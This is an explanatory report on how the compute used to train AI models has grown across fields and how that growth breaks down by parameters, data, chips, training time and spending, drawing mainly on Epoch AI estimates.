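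Developers began to train models on images and text together, because a model that handles both is more useful than one that only labels pictures. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 198 were language models, 30 of which also handled images. Much of the money that once went into separate vision models is now counted under language.

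### Language

GPT-1, an early language model, used about 1/480 as much training computation as the largest model of 2018. In July 2019, RoBERTa, from Facebook and the University of Washington, used almost as much as ResNeXt. By Epoch AI's current figures, Nvidia's Megatron-BERT used more than any earlier model that September, at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaStar used more still in October, Google's chatbot Meena used about as much as AlphaStar in January 2020, and GPT-3 used far more in May, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

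The growth rates in Epoch AI's May 2024 study fit this sequence. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (90% CI: 7.4x to 12.2x). For the ten largest language models, growth averaged 10.0x a year over the same period, but it was faster until mid-2020 and then slowed to 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x), close to the rate for frontier models of all kinds. Epoch AI interprets this as language models catching up with the frontier. Researchers in a field with small models can scale up quickly by using chips and clusters that other researchers already have. Once their models are the largest in the world, they have to wait for companies to build bigger clusters.

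A slowdown well before or well after language models reached the frontier would contradict that reading. Epoch AI's interval for the break, April 2019 to December 2021, includes the months when they reached it but is too wide to be a strict test. Growth that stayed fast after 2020 would also contradict the reading. The study could not rule out growth of 7x a year, and a version of the fit that allows a sudden jump gives 6.7x, with a BIC almost identical to that of the version without a jump.

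Later models make growth of 7x per year look unlikely. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 13 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It would have needed nearly two million H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization. A developer would struggle to hide a cluster of that size, even if it kept the model's training compute secret.

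A third objection is stronger. If other fields slowed down long before reaching the frontier, the slowdown in language could have had another cause and only coincided with catching up. Biology did slow down early, as described below. Catching up is still the best explanation for language, because growth slowed when language models reached the frontier and then matched the frontier's rate, but it doesn't explain the slowdown in every field.

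Developers have also had the strongest reasons to keep scaling language models. They have trillions of tokens of text to train on, and one model can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation, so a single large run serves many customers. Scaling has improved models this reliably in few other fields. Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from making them larger.

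### Video and images

Video generation comes closest to language in training compute, though the evidence is limited. Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI judged that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 took more than that, but only by comparing their output and their developers' resources. It thought two other leading video models, Kling and Seedance, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, but could not rule out that they took more.

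Two other estimates for large video models are similar or somewhat lower. Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video of how a physical scene might develop, and the largest took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Denain and Wu estimated that training MiniMax's Hailuo 02 cost $5 million to $51 million. At $2 per hour for an H800 and 25% utilization, that buys between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Image generators seem to need far less compute than video generators. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took under 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Movie Gen's total. In mid-2025 Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards even though its developer, a small company, probably couldn't afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that extra compute gives little advantage. Video is harder because a model has to keep objects and movement consistent across many frames, and each clip contains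 far more data than a single picture. Developers disclose so little about either kind of model that a much larger image generator could exist without outsiders knowing.

### Biology

Many biology models work like language models but train on the amino acid sequences of proteins or the nucleotide sequences of DNA. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the compute used to train these models had grown 8–10x a year over six years. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, used a larger dataset and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and slower growth afterwards.

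Epoch AI then measured the slowdown using the four largest models at each point in time.

| Type of model | Growth slowed in | Growth per year since then | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein language models | May 2021 | 3.7x | 2.0–6.0x |
| Specialized models, such as AlphaFold | May 2022 | 2.2x | 1.1–7.4x |

These rates come from only 18 and 17 models. Using the ten largest instead changes the rate to 2.7x for protein language models and 4.3x for specialized models, where the interval runs from 0.3x to 22x. For protein language models, a trend with a break fits better than a straight line by only two BIC points, so the evidence for a slowdown is much weaker than at the general frontier.

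Growth also appears slow among the largest individual models. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model, on 768 A100 chips in the first half of 2023. It took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice what GPT-3 had used three years earlier. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes the DNA model of the same name, released in February 2025, as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release. It has 40 billion parameters, and if that version trained on all 9.3 trillion tokens in its data, the usual rule of thumb gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. On that estimate, training compute grew only about 2.2x a year between the two models.

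A year later, the most computation used to train a biology model had hardly changed. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) report using 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train a DNA model with 28 billion parameters on 9.7 trillion tokens. Grok 4 used over 200 times as much as either this model or the largest from a year earlier.

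Money explains part of the gap. Universities produce most biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, and a run of 10^24 FLOP can cost several million dollars. But data is a bigger limit than compute, according to the same report. GenBank, a public database of DNA, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, and the main archive of experimentally measured protein structures grew by 6.5%. The compute used to train the largest protein language models was growing several times faster.

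An experiment by Munsamy and colleagues supports the idea that the data determines how much compute helps. They trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of DNA from their own collection and from public data. As compute rose, errors fell faster on their own collection, whose DNA fragments average 18,000 letters, compared with 4,000 in the public data. The comparison used only six models, and Basecamp Research, the company behind the project, owns the better-performing collection. Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast episode with the lead developer of the ESM protein models, offers some support for scaling, reporting that the models became predictably better at capturing protein structure and function as compute increased.

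President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". xTrimoPGLM-100B had already used six times the lower threshold, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, which used around 20 times the lower threshold, appeared the next month.

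While the order was in force, its biology rule covered only models trained primarily on biological sequences. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on protein and gene databases, used more than 10^23 operations, but most of its data was text. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model using 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still fall outside the rule, because the sequences would be a minority of its training data.

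### Robotics

Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis covers models that control robots handling physical objects. It includes training compute estimates for 26 models and a trend line fitted to the 14 that ranked among the five largest at release. The line rises from 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025, or about 4.5x a year. Compute for frontier models has grown at a similar rate, so robotics models still use about a hundredth as much compute.

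The figure of "about 1% of the frontier" is too high for 2025. The largest robot model that year was a Cosmos model that Meta researchers fine-tuned for robot control. It took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of Grok 4's total. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 took 5.8 × 10^23, and π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, took 6.1 × 10^22. The largest entry from any year is PaLM-SayCan (2022). It is large because its total includes the training of PaLM, a Google language model that it used without further training.

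Most of the compute in these totals has little to do with robotics. Epoch AI counts the full training history of every component that affects a robot's actions, so the total for a model built on a large vision-language model includes the compute used to train the vision-language model. In a subset of ten models, the most compute used for robotics alone was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5. Epoch AI also excludes compute used to simulate training data, which may lower the robotics totals.

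Companies that train robotics models often have far more compute available than they use for them, so money is unlikely to be the main limit. Robots produce little training data because someone usually has to operate a machine or record its movements, and Epoch AI concluded that this scarcity is a key constraint. Larger language models don't easily solve the problem. In *How frontier AI models could leapfrog*, ameliakmichael argues that a robot needs a vision-language model good enough to identify the objects on a table, but a better one does not necessarily plan movements better. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure AI's Helix uses one with 7 billion.

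Generalist AI, a robotics company, is trying to remove the data constraint. It trained the base model for GEN-1 on recordings from devices that people wore during everyday activities, with no robot data. According to The Robot Report, the dataset contains half a million hours of real-world data. Generalist AI's *Beyond World Models* (2026) reports that the company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, so the model inherits almost nothing from a language model. Epoch AI's comparison predates GEN-1. If scarce data is holding robotics back, companies with datasets like this one should be able to make good use of much larger training runs, and the hundredfold gap should start to narrow.

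## Growth in parameter counts and training data

Pretraining a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so compute grows only when developers use more active parameters or process more tokens. Most of the growth up to GPT-3 in 2020 came from parameters, but most of the growth since then seems to have come from data.

### Model sizes up to 2022

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted trend lines to the parameter counts of 238 notable models. Growth sped up sharply in mid-2018, led by language models.

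| Years and models | Models | Doubling time in months (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018, all | 109 | 39.1 (36.4–40.7) | 1.2x |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 4.2 (3.5–4.3) | 7x |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8.0 (7.0–9.8) | 2.8x |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | none |

The last two rows split the recent models at what the researchers called the parameter gap. From 2020, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between. The researchers simulated datasets with the same trend and random scatter, and estimated the chance of a gap that wide at about one in 100,000. When they used only the 71 language models, where most of the gap was, the chance was about 2%, which is much weaker evidence that the gap was not random.

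"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" (2022) favours two explanations for the scarcity of language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, without much confidence in either. The first is that a single server of 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Larger models had to be split across servers, which took a lot of engineering, and once developers had done that work it made sense to train something much larger. However, developers contacted for the paper did not name this as a major factor. The second is that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and developers who wanted to outperform it started from that size.

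The gap in parameter counts closed within a couple of years, as the researchers had expected. Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend* lists three models that fall within it, LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B from early 2023 and Yi-34B from November 2023.

### More data per parameter

Growth in model size stalled soon after the 2022 study. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He inferred this mainly from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o ran about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the model released between them. He warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

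Part of the change came from research on scaling laws, the equations that predict a model's performance from its size and training data. The 2020 version implied that developers should train very large models on relatively little text. DeepMind's 2022 version, named after its model Chinchilla, implied that they should use far more text per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used almost the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

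That shift could happen only once, but Erdil also gave commercial reasons for going further. After ChatGPT, running models for users became a large part of developers' spending, and a small model is cheaper to run however much compute went into training it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta raised the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, and training compute rose about tenfold. Reasoning models strengthen the incentive to keep models small because they generate many tokens that users never see. Developers can also make a small model stronger through distillation, synthetic data and more post-training.

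Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. In December 2024 he gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of leading models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Developers have not published the sizes of those models, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model. His forecast has been more accurate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Kimi K3* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

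### Total and active parameters

Like most recent large open-weight models, Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, and it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This active parameter count largely determines its training compute, while the total count affects how much memory it needs. The table applies the formula to some of the largest open-weight models. The figures come from the online *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, except those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

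| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | 6 × active × tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 | 17 | 40 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
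| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1,000 | 32 | 30.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but used about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The ratio of total to active parameters also varies between models. It is about 6 to 1 for GPT-4, if the leaked figures are right, 10 to 1 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion total, 55 billion active), and 33 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

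Total and active parameters can therefore grow at quite different rates. DeepSeek's largest model grew from 236 billion parameters in May 2024 to 1.6 trillion two years later, about 2.5x a year, while its active parameters grew from 21 billion to 49 billion, about 1.5x a year. The analyst firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). That is plausible for total parameters. The largest model in the 2022 study had about 2 trillion, and Kimi K3, released four or five years later, has 2.8 trillion, an increase of 7% to 9% a year.

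But the 2-trillion figure is a misleading starting point, because the largest early models were also mixtures of experts. One of them, Google's Switch from 2021, took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train. Omdia also found that models called "small" now tend to have 7 to 14 billion parameters, up from about 100 million, so typical models may be growing quickly even though the largest are not.

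### Training data

Estimates of how fast language datasets grow have risen over time. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an early analysis of more than 200 notable models, estimated that datasets grew 1.6x a year for language and 1.3x for vision. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) used about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024 and estimated 2.4x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. Epoch AI now estimates 3.7x a year for language models. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, charted Epoch AI's data as of May 2025 and gave 3.6x.

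The latest growth rates partly reflect which models are on the list. Around 2017 and 2018, many notable language models were academic projects trained on one or two million tokens, and the list includes almost no such models from recent years. The largest datasets grew more slowly, from GPT-3's 0.37 trillion tokens in May 2020 to Qwen3's 36 trillion in April 2025, which is about 100-fold, or 2.5x a year.

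Since then the largest reported datasets have stopped growing. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, from April 2025, is still the highest figure in the table above. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a 2026 model with about a trillion parameters, was trained on 27 trillion, according to *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. Villalobos and colleagues put the largest datasets of 2024 at around 10 trillion tokens. Growth of 2.4x a year from that level would have produced datasets of 58 trillion tokens by 2026, and growth of 3.7x a year, 137 trillion. The leading closed developers could be using that much, but they don't publish the size of their datasets.

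Epoch AI lists one far larger dataset, of 150 trillion tokens, for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It lists only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. The larger number may have been estimated from the model's compute, so it is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text.

Some of the recent growth also comes from images and synthetic data rather than new human writing. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Arcee, an American developer, trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic. Villalobos and colleagues had expected developers to need such sources eventually. They estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion, and that developers would use up the effective supply of public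 human text between 2026 and 2032. Their median estimate was 2028, when datasets would hold around 400 trillion tokens. Growing from 33 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in two years would require an increase of 3.5x a year.

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a language model, reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, but the model's tokenizer lets a single token cover several words. The developers estimate that other common tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

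Older entries in Epoch AI's data may be in words rather than tokens. BOND labels the data as words in one chart and as tokens in another. For GPT-4, Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion, while according to leaked reports, OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so training on 4.9 trillion words twice would mean processing about 12 trillion tokens.

### Do the growth rates fit together?

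By the same formula, the growth rate of compute should equal the growth rate of active parameters times that of tokens. Compute grows 5x a year and data 3.6x, so active parameters can grow only about 1.4x a year (5 / 3.6).

Nobody appears to have published a trend line for active parameters, but individual cases allow a rough comparison. In the first two rows of this table, growth in tokens processed is the growth in compute divided by the growth in parameters. GPT-4's parameter count comes from leaks. Compute in the last row is calculated from the developer's figures.

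| Step | Compute | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Active parameters, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3, 2018–2020 | 17,000x | 1,500x | 12x | about 39x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020–2023 | 67x | 1.6x | 42x | 1.2x |
| DeepSeek-V2 to V4-Pro, 2024–2026 | 9.5x | 2.3x | 4.1x | 1.5x |

The last two steps are close to 1.4x, while the first is much larger. GPT-1 was tiny for its time, which exaggerates the early rate, but its size can't fully account for such a large shift from parameter growth to data growth. Growth in active parameters may be picking up again. Moonshot AI went from 32 billion in *Kimi K2* (2025) to 104 billion in Kimi K3, a 3.3x increase in a year.

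The agreement with 1.4x is partly coincidence, because the two rates behind it describe different models. The 5x growth in compute is for the five largest language models at any time since 2020, while the 3.6x growth in training data is for all notable language models over about fifteen years. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, which would imply parameter growth of 2.6x a year. Pairing the 5x instead with the 2.5x growth of the largest datasets would imply 2x a year. The published rates are therefore consistent with parameter growth of 1.4x to 2.6x a year, far below the 7x that Villalobos and colleagues measured for total parameters between 2018 and 2022.

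Repeated passes over the data can also make the two sides differ. Dataset size counts each example once, however often the model trains on it (Our World in Data, 2026), while the formula uses the total number of tokens processed. The original Transformer processed 7.5 billion tokens, about four times the 1.9 billion that Epoch AI lists as its dataset size. If the average number of passes doubled over five years, that alone would add 1.15x a year to compute and reduce the implied growth in parameters from 1.4x to 1.2x a year.

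Reinforcement learning probably matters more for the newest models. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP for one pass through 40 trillion tokens, the model would need about 2 trillion active parameters, twenty times as many as Kimi K3. Even if half the computation went to reinforcement learning, the model would need about 1 trillion. Grok 4 may be that large, or xAI may have pretrained it on far more data than any open developer has reported. But the model could be smaller if reinforcement learning took a large share of the computation, and reported dataset sizes do not normally include the tokens generated in that phase.

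### Disclosure and the use of parameter counts

Epoch AI's database has parameter counts for 64% of its models but training compute for only 38%, because anyone with the code or a description of the architecture can add up the parameters layer by layer. The number of passes over the training data, which is also needed to calculate compute, is available for 22%. Even developers of open-weight models sometimes don't disclose how much data they used. Five of the 39 models in the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, including Mistral Large 2 and Grok-1, have no published token count.

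Epoch AI's database lists the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model, which for Kimi K2 is 31 times the active count. Even the active count is a poor guide to training compute, because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of data. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens as the largest. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for GPT-3's dataset.

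## Chips, cluster size, training time and spending behind the growth

Parameters and data determine how many operations a training run needs. The growth in compute can also be broken down by the hardware that performs those operations, because the chip-time formula holds for every run:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × time × utilization

If each of the four factors grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of compute is the four rates multiplied together. Since 2018, developers of frontier models have scaled up mainly by using more chips and running them for longer. Faster chips contributed a little over a quarter of the growth.

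### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the logarithm of each factor, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time. It repeated the fits on 500 bootstrap samples. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are narrower than 90% intervals.

| Factor | Growth per year | Interval | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
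|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 0.425 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 0.344 | 27% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65x | | 1.294 | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62x | 1.428 | |

The shares use logarithms because growth rates multiply, while their logarithms add. The share for chips is 0.525 divided by the sum of the three logarithms, 1.294, or 41%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

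The three growth rates multiply to only 3.65x a year because each trend line was fitted to a different set of models. A developer might disclose how many chips it used to train a model but not how long training took, so the model counts towards only one of those trends. When Epoch AI kept only the models with all three figures and fitted a line to their product, it got 4.27x a year, close to the direct figure. The shares still come from the three separate lines, which together account for about 91% of the logarithmic growth in compute.

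Utilization may have improved too. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose 1.1x a year (90% CI: 1.0x to 1.2x), which would be 7% of the growth. Including it raises 3.65x to 4.0x and seems to close most of the gap, but this may be a coincidence, because the models with complete data already reach 4.27x without it. At 1.1x a year, utilization would take a little over five years to go from 30% to 50%, and after that there is little left to gain.

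These estimates depend somewhat on the sample. If it is limited to the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the series starts in 2017, speed per chip grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x.

### Larger clusters

According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Google used 800 GPUs in 2016 to train NASv3, a system that designed neural networks, and Meta used 16,384 H100s in 2024 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Between those two runs, the number of chips grew about 1.5x a year. Closed developers have used larger clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, according to leaked figures, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s by March 2025.

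*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured 57 clusters that were among the ten fastest when they started operating. The 16-bit speed of such clusters grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Colossus had seven times as many chips as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, and each chip was about eight times as fast.

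The study also estimated how fast a cluster each training run needed by dividing the run's compute by its duration and assuming 40% utilization. That speed grew 3.4x a year for the largest runs, compared with 3.0x for the largest company clusters, a difference that could be due to chance. Training time grew 1.4x a year, and multiplying that by 3.0x gives 4.2x, in line with the growth in compute.

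For most of this period, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so developers could enlarge a single run without waiting for a new cluster. By mid-2025, xAI at least had lost much of this spare capacity. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would have occupied all 200,000 chips in its Colossus cluster for 51 days.

The largest data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the largest in May 2026 had 760,000. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site grew 3.3x a year. Simulating errors in the data gave a range of 2.3x to 5.1x. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard listed Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

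But a data centre can be larger than any training cluster in it, because its owner may divide it between several jobs or use much of it to serve customers. Infobae reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs, four times as many as it used for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, which is growth of about 1.5x a year. If the chips were H100s, each was 3.2 times as fast as GPT-4's. If they were twice as fast as H100s, each was 6.3 times as fast as GPT-4's, and faster chips would have contributed more than extra chips between these two models, contrary to the average since 2018.

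### Training across several sites

Electricity is the main reason to split a run between sites. The power needs of leading clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, when Colossus needed about 300 megawatts. If that growth continues, the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Several sites could each draw power from a different part of the grid.

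The difficulty is communication between sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results before every update. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits, one set of results is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries one terabit per second. If computing each update takes 10 seconds, the chips could spend more time idle than computing. Developers can build faster links, compress the results or combine them less often, though the last two may affect how well the model learns.

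It is unclear whether frontier developers have trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters. Yet in June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that clusters joining several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the frontier. The two statements are consistent only if the earlier models used separate clusters on one campus.

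By late May 2026, three sites that OpenAI uses (Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and Stargate Abilene in Texas) had a combined capacity of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 1.75 times that of the largest single site at the time. This total includes whatever capacity Microsoft uses itself. The gain from joining the three sites would equal about six months of growth in single-site capacity, and a developer can make such gains only until it runs out of sites to join.

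### Faster chips and shorter numbers

The speed of AI chips in general has improved 1.38x a year at 16-bit precision and 1.28x a year at 32-bit. Leading clusters have improved faster, at 1.6x a year, because their owners buy the newest chips.

Developers can also get more speed from a chip by using numbers with fewer bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles peak speed. If the whole field moved from 16 to 8 bits over four years, the change would multiply the annual growth factor for compute by about 1.19 during those years, but would not contribute to growth afterward.

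New number formats take years to spread. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, the two common 16-bit formats each reached half of new models by about their third year. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028. Developers can lose some of their work by switching to the faster format, as the Apertus developers' failed switch to 8 bits shows.

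Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes this workable by giving each small group of numbers its own 8-bit scale factor and each whole array a 32-bit one. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to 8-bit training on models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. However, Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, found consistent instabilities in formats of this family, along with ways to reduce them. An October 2026 comparison of training recipes, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), covered only medium-scale models. 4-bit arithmetic may contribute to future growth in training computation, but it explains little of the growth so far.

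### Why runs cannot lengthen for ever

Estimates of the growth in training time range from 1.2x a year for notable models to 1.53x for the frontier models in the table above. Based on 38 language models that were among the five largest at release, Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% CI 1.3x to 1.5x).

A run that takes longer must start earlier if the developer wants the model by a given date. It then uses older chips and older training methods. Suppose progress in both multiplies what a fixed budget can achieve by *g* each year, and the developer can't upgrade during the run. The value of a run that lasts *T* years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to:

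*T* × *g*^(−*T*)

The first part rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because a longer run starts with worse technology. The product is highest when *T* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

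The model ignores that hardware improves in jumps and that, in Epoch AI's view, developers can add new chips during a run. If they could also adopt better algorithms midway, only hardware progress would count against a long run, and the same formula would give a best length of more than three years. There are also reasons to train for much less than 8.6 months. A four-month run achieves about 80% as much as the best one, and a company whose competitors release new models every few months may accept that loss.

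If training runs keep getting longer by 1.4x a year, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies that a frontier model released in September 2026 would train for about seven months. Infobae puts Astra's training run at 90 to 120 days, not much longer than the 90 to 100 days in the GPT-4 leak. If both figures are right, longer runs have added very little to the growth in OpenAI's training compute since GPT-4.

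If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, compute will grow more slowly. The table removes the time factor from three estimates.

| Models | Compute growth now | Growth with constant training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release, since 2018 | 4.17x | 2.7x |
| Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5x | 3.6x |
| Frontier language models, as if every run lasted a year | 4.8x | 3.2x (90% CI: 2.3–4.3x) |

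The first two rows show compute growth divided by growth in training time, which was 1.53x and 1.4x respectively. The third is Epoch AI's own calculation, which used 19 models with known training times to estimate how much compute their hardware would have supplied in one year. In the second row, removing the growth in training time lengthens the doubling time from 5.2 to 6.5 months, so after three years the largest run would use 2.7 times less compute than on the original trend.

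If training time stops growing, developers could make up for it by using more chips. To keep compute growing 5x a year, they would have to use about 3.5x as many chips per run each year, assuming chips keep getting 1.41x faster annually. While training time is still growing 1.4x a year, they need only about 2.5x as many. Individual runs would then take up a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

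### Growth in spending

The same growth can be divided by money instead of hardware:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at the time. They found that this cost grew 2.4x a year (90% CI: 2.0x to 2.9x).

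Chips are still useful after a run ends, so the estimate charges each run only for the value its chips lost in the meantime. This is called amortization. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose 28% of their value a year, because newer ones offer more computation per dollar. The approximate formula is:

amortized cost = value of a chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

The factor is 0.32 instead of 0.28 because it is the rate of loss at the start of a year, before the value has fallen. The value of a chip includes its share of the servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, or $32,000 for each of the 25,000 chips in the leak. If those chips were two years old when training began, they were worth about $17,000 each. The 95-day run used 6,500 chip-years, so it cost about $35 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $40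 million, including energy.

The purchase price is therefore twenty times the amortized cost, and it better reflects how much money a developer needs to start. It grew at a similar rate, 2.5x a year. Cost estimates based on cloud rental prices also grew at a similar rate, but were about twice the amortized cost on average.

Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing 3.5x a year. The table combines each spending rate with a growth rate for operations per dollar and compares the result with the measured growth in compute.

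| Spending estimate | Spending growth | Operations per dollar | Implied compute growth | Measured compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, all models | 2.4x | 1.38x | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips | 3.0x | 1.38x | 4.1x | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI's dashboard | 3.5x | 1.49x | 5.2x | 5x |

In the first row, about 1.3x a year of growth is unexplained. Part of this gap probably arises because the 1.38x figure measures chips at 32 bits, which leaves out the gain from moving to shorter number formats. Better utilization may explain some of the rest. Another likely cause is Google's TPU chips, whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate because Google doesn't sell them. Without the models trained on TPUs, spending grew about 3x a year and the gap almost disappears, though only 22 models remain.

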